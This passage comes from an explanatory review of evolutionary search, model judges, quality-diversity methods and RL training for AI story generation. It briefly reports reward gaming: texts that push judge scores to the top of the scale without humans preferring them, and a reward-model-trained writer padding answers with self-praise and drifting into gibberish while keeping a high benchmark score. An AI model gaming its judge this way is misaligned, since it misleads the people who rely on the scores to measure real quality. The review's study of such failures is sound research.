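| Fascination | 87.78 | 87.71 | 87.09 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
| Completeness | 87.45 | 88.30 | 87.83 | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| Originality | 83.37 | 78.96 | 77.78 | 3.12 | 2.66 |
| Overall | 86.20 | 84.99 | 84.23 | 3.30 | 3.20 |

StorySpark's lead of 1.21 points over CPX comes almost entirely from originality. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the search, scored the same premises and also ranked StorySpark first, with a lead of 1.24 points overall and a larger lead of 6.61 for originality. The result therefore doesn't depend only on the judge that guided the search, though the two judges may share a bias.

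When GPT-5.2 compared premises in pairs, StorySpark beat every other method in direct matches, but CPX had the highest Elo rating. These results are compatible because a method's Elo rating depends on its matches against all the others.

StorySpark's lead of 0.10 in the human ratings is too small to show that its premises are better overall. It comes from 20 premises per method, and a different 20 could easily have reversed it. If the average rating varies by half a point from one premise to another, two equally good methods would typically differ by about 0.16. The gain of 0.46 for originality is more likely to be real, and it matches what both judges found. The raters were unpaid students from the team's network, so their taste may not match that of the stories' readers.

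People disagreed with the judge on fascination, the criterion closest to what a writer needs from a premise. The judge scored StorySpark well ahead of a collection of Reddit writing prompts, at 87.78 to 82.26, but people rated StorySpark at 2.70, below the Reddit prompts at 2.81 and MoPS at 2.90. Here too, the gaps between people's ratings are within the range of chance. But if the search had made premises much more appealing, these ratings should have shown an improvement, and they didn't.

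The team also had one model expand 100 premises from each method into stories. About 37% of the stories from StorySpark's premises scored above 84, roughly twice the share for the strongest baseline, and GPT-5.2 also ranked these stories first. It is encouraging that the advantage carried over to full stories, although only models judged the results.

The baselines had a smaller search budget than StorySpark. CPX wrote each premise directly, with no scores or comments to guide it, while StorySpark used about 18 calls per premise. The judge's overall scores for CPX premises had a standard deviation of 1.90. If they followed a bell curve, discarding the lower-scoring half would raise the average from 84.99 to about 86.5, above StorySpark's 86.20. That would take only four calls for each premise kept, two for writing and two for scoring.

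The actual gain could be smaller, since scores may bunch together near the top. The calculation also gives CPX an advantage StorySpark did not have, because StorySpark kept all 288 final premises regardless of their final scores. Even so, Yang and colleagues' results can't show that evolving a premise piece by piece is better than writing more premises and discarding some.

Removing mutation and crossover from StorySpark lowered quality the most, while removing the competition for shared places had a smaller effect. This is some evidence that mutation and crossover matter more than the competition, which fits what Gideoni and colleagues found for code.

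### Selecting with a noisy judge

Scoring every draft once and keeping the top few takes the fewest judge calls, but it is also the most vulnerable to the judge's random errors, because one unlucky score can eliminate a good story. Averaging several scores for each draft can reduce this risk, as can requiring a clear lead before a new draft replaces its parent. Expert writers agreed with Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model 72.2% of the time when its scores for two texts differed by more than one point, compared with 66% overall.

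But a single expert edit raises the score by only about 0.2, so a loop that required a one-point lead would reject nearly every good edit if it judged them one at a time. It should instead make about five changes before scoring the story again, though it would then be harder to tell which of the five had helped.

Tournaments base the decision on many verdicts. In AlphaWrite, if the judge picks the worse of two evenly rated stories, the better one loses 16 points, which it can win back. A knockout would eliminate it. With eight stories, a knockout needs only seven matches, but if the judge picks the better story 76% of the time, the best one wins all three rounds only 44% of the time. AlphaWrite also keeps its three winners in the next generation, where they compete again, so a story that won by luck may not last. StorySpark doesn't retest earlier pieces, although a weak background can end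 up with fewer descendants.

The judge reads two stories in each match, so fifty matches among ten stories take as much reading as scoring every story ten times, and they may not produce a better ranking. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested comparisons against single ratings on academic papers. Comparisons agreed better with human scores at first, but the advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers. A loop that keeps the top three stories needs only the ordering, so if the same holds for fiction, averaging repeated scores could work as well as a tournament.

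Pareto selection protects a candidate from a low score on one criterion, but a single mistakenly high score can also be enough to raise a candidate's rank. In the table of twists, suppose the judge gives the bill 79 for originality when it deserves 70. No other twist dominates it any more, so it moves up to rank 1. Averaging dilutes the error, raising the bill's average only from 80 to 83, still behind the two leading twists.

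How much Pareto ranking helps also depends on how closely the scores are related. If the three scores were unrelated random numbers, nearly four of six twists would get rank 1 on average, so the ranking would do little to narrow the choice. Pareto ranking would give nearly the same order as a single grade if the scores rose and fell together, as they did for the model judges in the 60-model experiment. It is most useful when the criteria measure different things and the judge can tell them apart. In StorySpark's results, at least originality behaved differently from the other two criteria.

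Yang and colleagues ran the judge in a deterministic mode, which should give a premise the same scores every time. This makes the search easier to reproduce but doesn't make the scores more accurate, and scoring the same premise again can't average out an error. A writer would have to vary the judge's prompt or allow some randomness to find out how stable a score is.

A more efficient approach is to record how uncertain each rating is and choose comparisons that could change the outcome. *DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in an evolutionary loop where one model is both writer and judge. After each batch of comparisons, the program fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts so far and gives each candidate an estimated quality μ and an uncertainty σ. It then draws a random value for each candidate from a bell curve centred on μ with width σ, and pairs up the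 candidates with the highest draws. A candidate gets more comparisons if its estimated quality is high or very uncertain.

The program stops comparing candidates that are almost certainly not the best. Suppose three lighthouse drafts have these estimates, and the program allows two σ on either side:

| Draft | μ | σ | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morag | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Anders | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
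| Ingrid | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.9 to −0.1 |

Ingrid's draft drops out because the top of its range is below the bottom of Morag's. Anders's draft stays because it could still turn out to be the best, and the next comparisons are between his draft and Morag's. The program picks parents by the same kind of random draw and adds some recent candidates with high uncertainty, so that new drafts get a fair trial. Fixed rules such as "keep the top three" can't distinguish a draft that has lost many comparisons from one that has hardly been compared.

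DUEL-EVOLVE reached 94% accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions, 20 percentage points above the strongest baseline, and 37% on a coding benchmark, more than 12 points above similar iterative methods. The search used no correct answers, so a model's own comparisons can guide a loop to better results. But a model can often identify which of two maths solutions contains an error, which ties its preferences to the right answer. With stories, the same method would find the judge's favourite draft in fewer comparisons, whether or not readers would agree.

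## Keeping the population varied

A selection rule that quickly finds the judge's favourite draft also tends to fill the population with that draft's relatives. In the lighthouse run, the writer keeps three of ten drafts and writes seven new ones from them. If each new draft has one parent, even a judge that picks survivors at random has a 70% chance of eliminating at least one of the three families at the next selection. After about five more rounds, on average, every draft descends from the same original. A judge with real preferences speeds this up, because drafts that share the qualities it prefers often share a parent.

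*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a search that kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts. The texts were varied at first, but as their scores rose, they came to use similar phrases and styles.

Sameness then slows further progress, because fusing two stories about Morag's letter mostly produces another story about Morag's letter. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) uses the term *premature convergence* for the point at which most candidates are alike and most mutations no longer improve them. According to *PACEvolve* (2026), language models in evolutionary loops add to the problem because they often generate ideas similar to those already in the prompt, so the search keeps refining one idea when a better one lies elsewhere.

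One remedy in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* is to replace part of the population when the best score has not risen for five generations. Another is fitness sharing, which lowers the score of any candidate with many close neighbours. Both came from work on prompts, but a story loop could use either.

### How alike the first drafts are

The loop may also start with less variety than the writer expects. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It compared pairs of answers using vectors that represent their meaning, with a maximum similarity of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower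 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Two answers can have a similarity above 0.8 and still express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of the same answers and found that pairs answering one request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither study has a human baseline, so it isn't clear whether people would repeat themselves less.

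Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. When they told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers' vectors spread out a good deal. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

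For the lighthouse writer, varying the first prompt is worth trying because it takes almost no effort. Using several models may add less variety than the writer would expect from their different names. Either way, selection can quickly remove the variety in the first drafts.

### One winner per cell

*Quality-diversity search* looks for many good candidates that differ in chosen ways, rather than for one winner. Its most common algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It divides the possible candidates into the cells of a grid, called the archive, and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. Here is an invented archive for the lighthouse story, with the judge's grades in brackets:

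| | Happy ending | Tragic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | Morag writes to Ellis, who comes to the island (8) | Empty |
| Horror | Ingrid outlasts the thing that answers her forecasts (5) | Anders learns who ordered the sheet music (7) |

At each step, the program picks a random story from the cells as the parent, whatever its grade, and the model writes a new story from it. The judge grades the new story and assigns it to a cell. If the cell is empty, the new story goes in. Otherwise, it replaces the story there only if it scores higher.

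Suppose the next three stories are these:

- A horror story with a happy ending scores 6. It replaces Ingrid's story, which scored 5.
- A romance with a happy ending scores 7. The program discards it, because Morag's story has an 8.
- A romance with a tragic ending scores 4. It goes into the empty cell.

The archive now holds stories with grades of 8, 7, 6 and 4. Keeping the four highest-graded stories instead would have given grades of 8, 7, 7 and 6, with two happy romances and no tragic one.

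A story that scores only a 4 can still be a useful parent. A weak tragic romance, for example, might contain the scene that a strong horror story needs. In *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024) describe such candidates, which a search for a single winner might throw away, as stepping stones to better ones. Their tests used mathematical functions and robots, not stories. StorySpark's reserved quota gives weak early ideas a similar chance.

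The usual measure of success is the *QD score*, the sum of the grades in all the filled cells. The three new stories raised it from 20 to 25. Five stories that each score 4 therefore count as much as two that each score 10.

When the judge is noisy, a story that gets a 9 by luck keeps its cell until another story scores higher, even if the judge correctly gives better stories an 8. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reduces this risk by keeping three evaluations of each story in the archive, comparing medians, and rescoring 10% of the archive every generation.

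### Stories about a spy and a politician

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* applied MAP-Elites to creative writing. Its method, QDAIF, uses language models to write candidates, grade them and assign them to cells. The stories had to be about a spy and a politician. A 13-billion-parameter model wrote each new story from a prompt containing earlier ones, as in Language Model Crossover.

A second model then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the text was a good story on the subject. The probabilities of the two answers gave a quality score between 0 and 1. The same technique placed the story on a scale from horror to romance, and on another from a tragic ending to a happy one. These probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so the team made the cells there much narrower. One cell covered 0.2 to 0.5, while another covered only 0.995 to 1.

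The team ran separate searches over genre (20 cells), ending (20 cells), and both together (a 10-by-10 grid). Another task was to write opinions on eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations with five random seeds.

QDAIF had a higher QD score than all four main alternatives on every task. The search that kept only the highest-scoring texts was not significantly better than using the same prompt 2,000 times, and was often worse on genre. But QDAIF is designed to raise QD score, and the alternatives made no use of the axes, so human ratings are a more independent test.

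Six people rated texts from 1 to 5, with two people reading each text. The table gives average ratings for quality.

| Method | Opinions | Stories (genre) | Stories (ending) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.13 |
| QDAIF | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.90 |
| Search for quality only | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.53 |
| Fixed examples, shuffled order | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.50 |
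| Random search | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.30 |

On average, people preferred the texts written with a fixed prompt and no search. That lead comes entirely from the opinion pieces, where the fixed prompt got a perfect score. On the two story tasks, QDAIF averaged 4.25 and the fixed prompt 3.70. When the team used the human ratings to calculate a QD score, which also counts how many categories the texts covered, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.772 and 0.767.

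The ratings are too few to be conclusive. Each figure for a single task rests on five texts from one run. Shuffling the three example texts in the prompt raised the rating for genre from 3.4 to 4.3 and lowered the one for endings from 4.0 to 2.6, so a one-point difference between methods could easily be due to chance. The raters were co-authors of the paper and their colleagues. They did not know which method had produced each text, but ratings from independent readers would have been stronger evidence.

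Quality-only search may have found a few excellent stories despite its low rating. The raters read texts from across the whole axis, from horror to romance for example, instead of each method's five best, so they could have missed those stories. Even so, 2,000 rounds of picking high scores did not produce a collection that people liked more than the unselected one.

The judge's scores explain part of this. Human ratings generally rose with the judge's score, but the two were uncorrelated among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1, where the team suspected reward hacking. Late in a run, many replacements happen in that range. A story scoring 0.998 replaces one scoring 0.996 in its cell, although the difference doesn't predict which one people would prefer.

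The judge was better at sorting stories by label than at grading them. It agreed with a person's label, such as "romance", "horror" or "neither", 73% of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other. When two people agreed on a label other than "neither", the judge matched them 95% of the time. Such a judge could be good enough to keep a population varied even when its grades can't tell the best stories apart.

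The starting texts also mattered. QDAIF began with three hand-written examples for each task. When it started from the model's own attempts instead, the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. Some of those stories had stray titles that the judge did not penalise. The average ratings of the methods in the table differ by much less, so a writer might gain more from writing three good examples than from choosing a better search algorithm.

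### Asking for variety directly

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" repeated the experiment on poems, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. The grid had five forms, from haiku to hymn, and five tones, from happy to reflective. GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score across the 25 cells was 250. In each of 200 iterations, GPT-4 rewrote a poem from the archive in a different form and tone.

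QDAIF averaged 130, compared with 76 for asking for 200 poems with no further guidance and 99 for rewriting the same starting poem every time. Evolution clearly helped, though some cells stayed empty, including several for limericks.

The team then named a random form and tone in each request. QDAIF now filled the grid, but asking for new poems of the named kinds also filled it, with an equally good QD score. If the writer knows which cells to fill, a list of requests can replace the search. Evolution did add continuity, because images from the starting poem's "fields of green waves" reappeared in later poems. The human study did not include poems, so GPT-4's judgments are the only evidence of their quality.

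Guo and colleagues evolve a short string of numbers that replaces part of the written prompt to steer the model. For stories, they report that this method reached a quality-diversity (QD) score of 63.3 with 500 evaluations, compared with 44.8 for QDAIF and 36.4 for ordinary sampling.

The gain came from filling more cells, 52% against 37% and 26% for the other two methods. Dividing the QD score by the share of filled cells gives the relative quality of the average story in a filled cell, which is almost the same for the new method and QDAIF and about 15% higher for ordinary sampling. Sampling may have filled only the easy cells, so this doesn't prove that it produces better stories. Even so, the higher QD score matters little to a writer who wants one good lighthouse story, and more to one who wants fifty different stories to choose from.

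### Searching for novelty

A grid needs axes, and the writer has to name them before the search begins. *Novelty search* needs only a way to measure how different two candidates are. It keeps those that are far from everything else. *Creative Exploration with Reasoning LLMs* describes Lluminate, a loop that turns each candidate into a vector and scores it by its average distance from its three nearest neighbours:

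novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) / 3

Suppose the three drafts closest to Morag's are at distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. Her draft's novelty is 0.12. A draft about a lighthouse on a dry seabed, with neighbours at 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36, scores 0.33 and is more likely to survive. If several more drafts use the seabed setting, the distances between them shrink and they no longer score highly.

The tests used shaders, which are short programs that draw animated patterns, and web pages that display the time. A population of 20 produced ten new candidates in each of 30 generations, with three runs per setting. The model followed exercises such as reversing an assumption or blending two concepts. Changing existing work produced more novelty than starting afresh, and combining several parents produced the most.

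The most diverse run also produced code almost twice as long as the code from runs without crossover or creative exercises. A longer program has more ways to differ from its neighbours, so part of the novelty may come from length. A story loop could have the same problem unless it held the word count fixed.

Lluminate also has no minimum standard of quality, which *Creative Exploration with Reasoning LLMs* acknowledges. This is a serious gap for fiction, because Christoph Heilig's sentence about eschatons and cryptographic hashes would be far from every sensible draft and so might survive for many generations. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 annotations on passages written by people and models. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, about 91% did not strike the experts as creative.

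*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF) tried novelty search on stories, measuring distance by genre and ending. On the 10-by-10 grid, novelty search had a significantly higher QD score than quality-only search. With a minimum quality score of 0.8, novelty search eventually scored within QDAIF's range, though it was slower and less consistent. The minimum did not help on the simpler tasks. It was more useful for a search that only rejected texts with too many words in common, because without it that search found varied texts of low quality.

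*One Model, Many Modes* applies a quality floor to prompts instead of stories. It evolves a set of general instructions for the model and adds one at a time. For a candidate instruction I, it calculates

s(I) = smallest difference between I and any instruction already in the set

The program measures difference by comparing the text that the instructions produce, so two instructions with different wording but the same effect count as close. The default instruction also counts as a member for this calculation. The program adds the candidate with the highest s among those that pass the quality floor. It then picks one instruction at random for each new piece of writing.

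A model judge's average score for diversity, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.92 to 3.43, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34, but it was measured against the base model's answers, so ordinary sampling was bound to score badly. The fall in quality is probably acceptable for a first generation of lighthouse drafts, since later rounds can improve them, but it is harder to accept in a finished story.

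A loop could also ask a judge whether a candidate is new. *QD-Rec* (2026) did this for recommendations. Its archive kept growing, but the average distance between entries hardly changed after about 100 evaluations, probably because the judge kept accepting new items within the range the archive already covered. A story archive built this way could fill up with minor variations on one plot, such as a letter to the wrong person.

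### Feedback without imitation

Variety can also disappear when writers read one another's work. *LLM Review* tests a way to share criticism without sharing revisions. Three copies of a model, each with a persona such as a humanistic or an ecological writer, draft a science fiction story of about 300 words. Each comments on the other two drafts and then revises its own without seeing the others' revisions. The method is based partly on research showing that people often have more original ideas when they brainstorm alone than in a group.

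The experiment used 100 prompts and, for the main comparison, a small Llama model as the writer. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character and world-building. LLM Review averaged 4.00. A discussion in which the writers read one another's evolving drafts averaged 3.84, a debate 3.74, and a single draft 3.54.

The paper credits LLM Review's advantage over discussion to the hidden revisions, but the two methods also differ in how they give feedback, and the measurements don't separate the two effects. The novelty measures compare each story with 1,003 old science fiction novels. LLM Review scored 0.441, discussion 0.435 and a single draft 0.345. Three identical stories could all be far from those novels, so checking whether the writers stayed different would require comparing their three stories with one another.

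Nine students also rated stories from LLM Review, but not those from the other methods. Their scores were close to the judge's, which supports the judge's grading of those stories but does not show that readers prefer them to the others. LLM Review takes about nine times as much computation as a single draft, and the experiment did not compare it with choosing the best of nine single drafts. Hiding revisions is still easy to try, since it only means leaving some text out of the prompt.

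### Who chooses the axes

In a grid search, only differences along the chosen axes count as variety. The researchers chose QDAIF's axes, and nothing in the search encouraged variation in anything else. When one axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero, with little about how the two characters interacted. Similarly, a search across genres would not try both first-person and third-person narrators unless someone asked for them.

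The lighthouse grid has the same limitation. A happy romance told by the gulls and one told by Morag share a cell, so the grid can keep only one of them. The stories in all four cells could still open with the same sentence.

Adding axes quickly becomes impractical. With five divisions per axis, two axes make 25 cells, three make 125 and four make 625. With four axes, a search of 2,000 iterations would have only about three attempts per cell. In the QDAIF experiments, searches along a single axis found a better top story, as rated by the judge, more often than searches of the full grid did.

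A compromise is to add an axis later. The QDAIF team started some searches with only genre or only ending as an axis and added the other after 1,000 iterations. These searches came close to the QD score of one that used both from the beginning, and their best stories more often scored higher. A writer could also add an axis after noticing, for example, that every keeper in the archive lives alone. The team suggested having a model propose new axes, but in this test they supplied the second one themselves.

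A program can easily compute some axes without a judge, but these measure little about the story itself. Guo and colleagues used several such axes: sentiment, formality, readability and the position of the text's meaning vector. The same plot written in simple prose and in formal prose may then occupy two cells. The axes should describe differences that the intended readers would notice and might use to choose between stories.

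Readers' tastes differ, which is a reason to keep several stories. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that model judges agreed less with human ratings on answers that divided opinion, even when overall quality was similar. Putting stories with and without a twist in separate cells keeps both kinds available, but the judge still picks the winner in each cell, and its grades are least reliable for the stories that divide readers most.

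## Training the model on its own best stories

The stories that survive a loop can also serve as training data. The three common ways to train on them differ in how much information they use from the judge's decisions.

### Winners, pairs and scores

*Fine-tuning on winners* continues the model's ordinary training on the stories that survived. For a request x and a winning story y, it reduces the loss

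L = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when it receives x. Training makes that story more likely, along with others like it. In the first generation of the lighthouse run, the model would learn from three stories and ignore the seven rejects.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, also learns from the losers. Three survivors and seven rejects make 21 pairs. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is

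L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l))])

Here π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward r replaced by β log(π / π₀). The replacement works because, if the goal is a high reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, the best possible model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Solving this for r gives β log(π / π₀) plus a constant. The constant is the same for both stories, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. DPO therefore needs the judge's choices but no separate reward model.

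Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the winner's log-probability by 3 and lowers the loser's by 5. The bracket equals 8, so the predicted chance that the winner is better rises from 0.5 to σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But lowering the winner's log-probability by 2 and the loser's by 10 reduces the loss by the same amount. DPO can therefore make both stories less likely, which shifts probability to texts that no judge has read.

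In the third method, reinforcement learning, the model writes new stories throughout training and learns from their scores. Most of the writing experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of stories for one request, the judge scores them, and each story gets an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For four lighthouse stories with an average grade of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.58, the advantages are:

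| Story | Grade | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morag | 8 | +2 | +1.26 |
| Anders | 7 | +1 | +0.63 |
| Ingrid | 5 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Tomas | 4 | −2 | −1.26 |

Training then makes the tokens of the first two stories more likely and those of the last two less likely. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the story. The clip keeps each update small. With ε = 0.2, a token in Morag's story that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit above 0.12. Most versions also penalise drift from the starting model. Every token shares its story's advantage, so a weak sentence in Morag's story gets the same push as a strong one, and only many other groups can correct this.

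Because GRPO subtracts the average, a judge that grades every story too high by the same amount does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier, because training can then change the model as much for a difference readers wouldn't notice as for a large one. Grades of 7.4, 7.3, 7.1 and 7.0 produce the same four advantages as the grades in the table, although Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert writers barely favoured the higher-scoring of two texts when the scores were less than half a point apart. If all four grades are equal, the model learns nothing from the group.

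A relative score can also reward a story that ignores the brief, if the judge likes it more than the others in its group. *RLMR* (2025) adjusts the reward so that any text that breaks a checkable constraint gets a negative advantage. If the request was for 500 words, a 900-word story would get a negative advantage even if the judge liked it best.

### One model as writer and judge

In *self-rewarding* training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model being trained writes several answers to a request and scores them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for DPO, and the retrained model then writes and judges the next round. Unlike a fixed reward model, it may get better at judging as it gets better at writing.

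The weakness is that the model has the same blind spots as writer and judge, so training on its own choices does nothing to correct its overrating of ornate prose. *Meta-rewarding* training, also from 2024, has the model compare its own judgments too, which trains it to judge as well as write. This may make its judgments more careful, but a bias present in all of them could remain.

More recent work on writing usually adds an outside source of feedback, such as human preferences or a separately trained judge. *Writer-R1* (2026), for example, mines its rubrics dynamically, so the judging criteria change during training. *UniCreative* (2026) changes how the model writes, requiring a plan for a novel but forbidding one for a poem or slogan.

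The AlphaWrite loop in *AlphaEvolve Writing* changes only the stories. But its tournament verdicts are already winner-loser pairs, so a user could train the model on them with DPO without further judging.

### Writing-Zero

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL alone could teach a base model to write well. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Their model had 32 billion parameters, and the tasks were mostly in Chinese.

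The judge started from the same base model. It first learned from 1,000 comparisons in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had picked the text people preferred, regardless of which text came first. RL then rewarded it for matching human choices on additional pairs. To compare two texts, it writes criteria suited to the task, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each text.

During training, the writer produces 16 responses to a request, and the program picks one at random as the reference. A response gets +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. These numbers serve directly as advantages, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If at least 13 of the 16 get the same verdict, the program skips the request, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

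Jia and colleagues also trained the base model with an ordinary reward model and GRPO. The table compares both versions with a model that learned from example answers. A model scores the responses to WritingBench, a public set of writing tasks. The in-house score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences for the team's own test requests.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house score | Mean length of response | Mean length of redundant explanation |
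|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Base model, reward model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

Redundant explanation is text in which the model justifies or praises its own answer. It made up 22% of the average response after training with the reward model, but under 5% for Writing-Zero. The run with the reward model also began to produce gibberish. It still got the highest WritingBench score in the table, although the in-house score reflected the failure.

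On a test set of creative writing pairs, the reward model agreed with people 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the judge behind Writing-Zero. So accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to which judge would train the better writer. But Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the update rule together, so we can't tell from the comparison which change prevented the padding.

People rated Writing-R1 but not Writing-Zero. Writing-R1 used the same judge and method but started from the model fine-tuned on examples, so the claim that a base model can learn to write well from RL alone is supported only by scores from models.

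### Screenwriters' choices as a reward

*Rewarding Creativity* used a similar method for fiction. It started with a 72-billion-parameter model that had extra training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. The model then trained on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each with a background, outline and character profiles that other models had inferred from the text. Finally, it trained with GRPO, using scores of +1 or −1 from comparisons with a random reference, as in Writing-Zero.

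The judge's training data included choices by professional screenwriters, and the judge agreed with them on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 60.0%, and a conventional reward model on 54.1%. The resulting model, RLCS, then wrote stories for 300 new prompts, and people compared them with stories from other models. The table shows these results alongside those for Writing-R1, which come from 166 comparisons against each rival.

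| Trained model | Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-R1 | The same model before RL | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Writing-R1 | RL with an ordinary reward model | 17% | 72% | 11% |
| RLCS | The same model before RL | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| RLCS | RL with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| RLCS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Both models clearly improved on their starting points. Writing-R1 beat the version trained with a reward model by 28 wins to 18, a lead that could easily be chance. RLCS has a much larger lead. When a reward model replaced the judge and nothing else changed, people still preferred the version trained with the judge 62.7% of the time. The judge also agreed better with experts than the reward model did.

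Among these experiments, this is the best evidence from human raters that RL can improve stories, though *Rewarding Creativity* doesn't state how many raters there were. It also compares only single drafts. Having the judge pick the best of eight drafts from the untrained model might have produced some of the same gain without any training.

### A judge and a reward model on greetings

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, such as wishes for the New Year or for someone's new car. Greetings are much shorter than stories and have a clear purpose, so a judge has less to consider.

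The reward model learned from 7,896 pairs. To label them, one model wrote the case for a greeting, another wrote the case against it, a third decided, and a fourth checked the decision. The judge was a prompted model that returned only 1 for good or 0 for bad. To improve the judge's prompt, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise as bad, and another analysed the judge's mistakes and suggested changes.

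Trained evaluators then scored the greetings on five qualities, including language and creativity. The table gives the percentage that passed.

| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| RL with the judge | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL with the reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL with the judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |

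People therefore confirmed a large gain from training, but not much difference between the two rewards. The judge's best results are ahead by only 0.4 and 1.2 points, and the reward model was ahead when RL followed fine-tuning, although Wei and colleagues describe the judge as clearly superior. The judge's real advantage was that it worked on the original model, while RL with the reward model did not converge without fine-tuning first.

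The judge was also lenient. On a test set labelled by how often people had clicked on and copied each greeting, it passed nearly 98% of the popular ones and about 27% of the unpopular ones. Under GRPO, a pass-or-fail reward also becomes less useful once most greetings pass. At a 92% pass rate, about half of all groups of eight contain only passes, and the model learns nothing from those groups. That may be a sensible place to stop for a greeting, but a story that merely passes could still have a lot of room to improve.

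### What selection adds

Without selection, a model learns little or nothing from text it wrote itself. Its own probabilities are already the best possible prediction of what it will write, so training on an unlimited sample of its output would leave it unchanged.

Training on a limited sample makes this worse because the sample can miss rare kinds of story. Suppose gulls narrate 1% of a model's lighthouse stories. A sample of 100 stories has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and a model trained only on that sample would be unlikely to write one again. Over many rounds, rare kinds of story disappear and errors build up. This is called *model collapse*, and it is most severe when generated text completely replaces the original data. In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, Gwern (2022) rejects the prediction that model collapse will ruin future models.

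Selection adds information that the sampling did not contain. One choice among N stories carries at most

log₂ N bits

which is 2 bits for four stories, 3.3 for ten and 6 for 64. It reaches this maximum only if every story had the same chance of winning beforehand. And the information is about the judge's preferences. If the judge picks at random, its choices say nothing about quality, and if it always picks the longest story, the model soon has nothing more to learn from it.

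Choosing the best of ten lighthouse drafts adds about 3.3 bits of information, which is what a single token carries on average at a perplexity of 10. Nearly everything in the winning draft came from the model itself. Getting so little information per story helps explain why RL needs so many judgments. Even for greetings, Wei and colleagues used a set of 4,000 requests.

In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own stories, with no outside judge. This can still help if the model is better at recognising a good ending than at writing one, because training uses its judgments to improve its writing, but it can't teach the model a preference it doesn't already have.

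### Repeated rounds of selection

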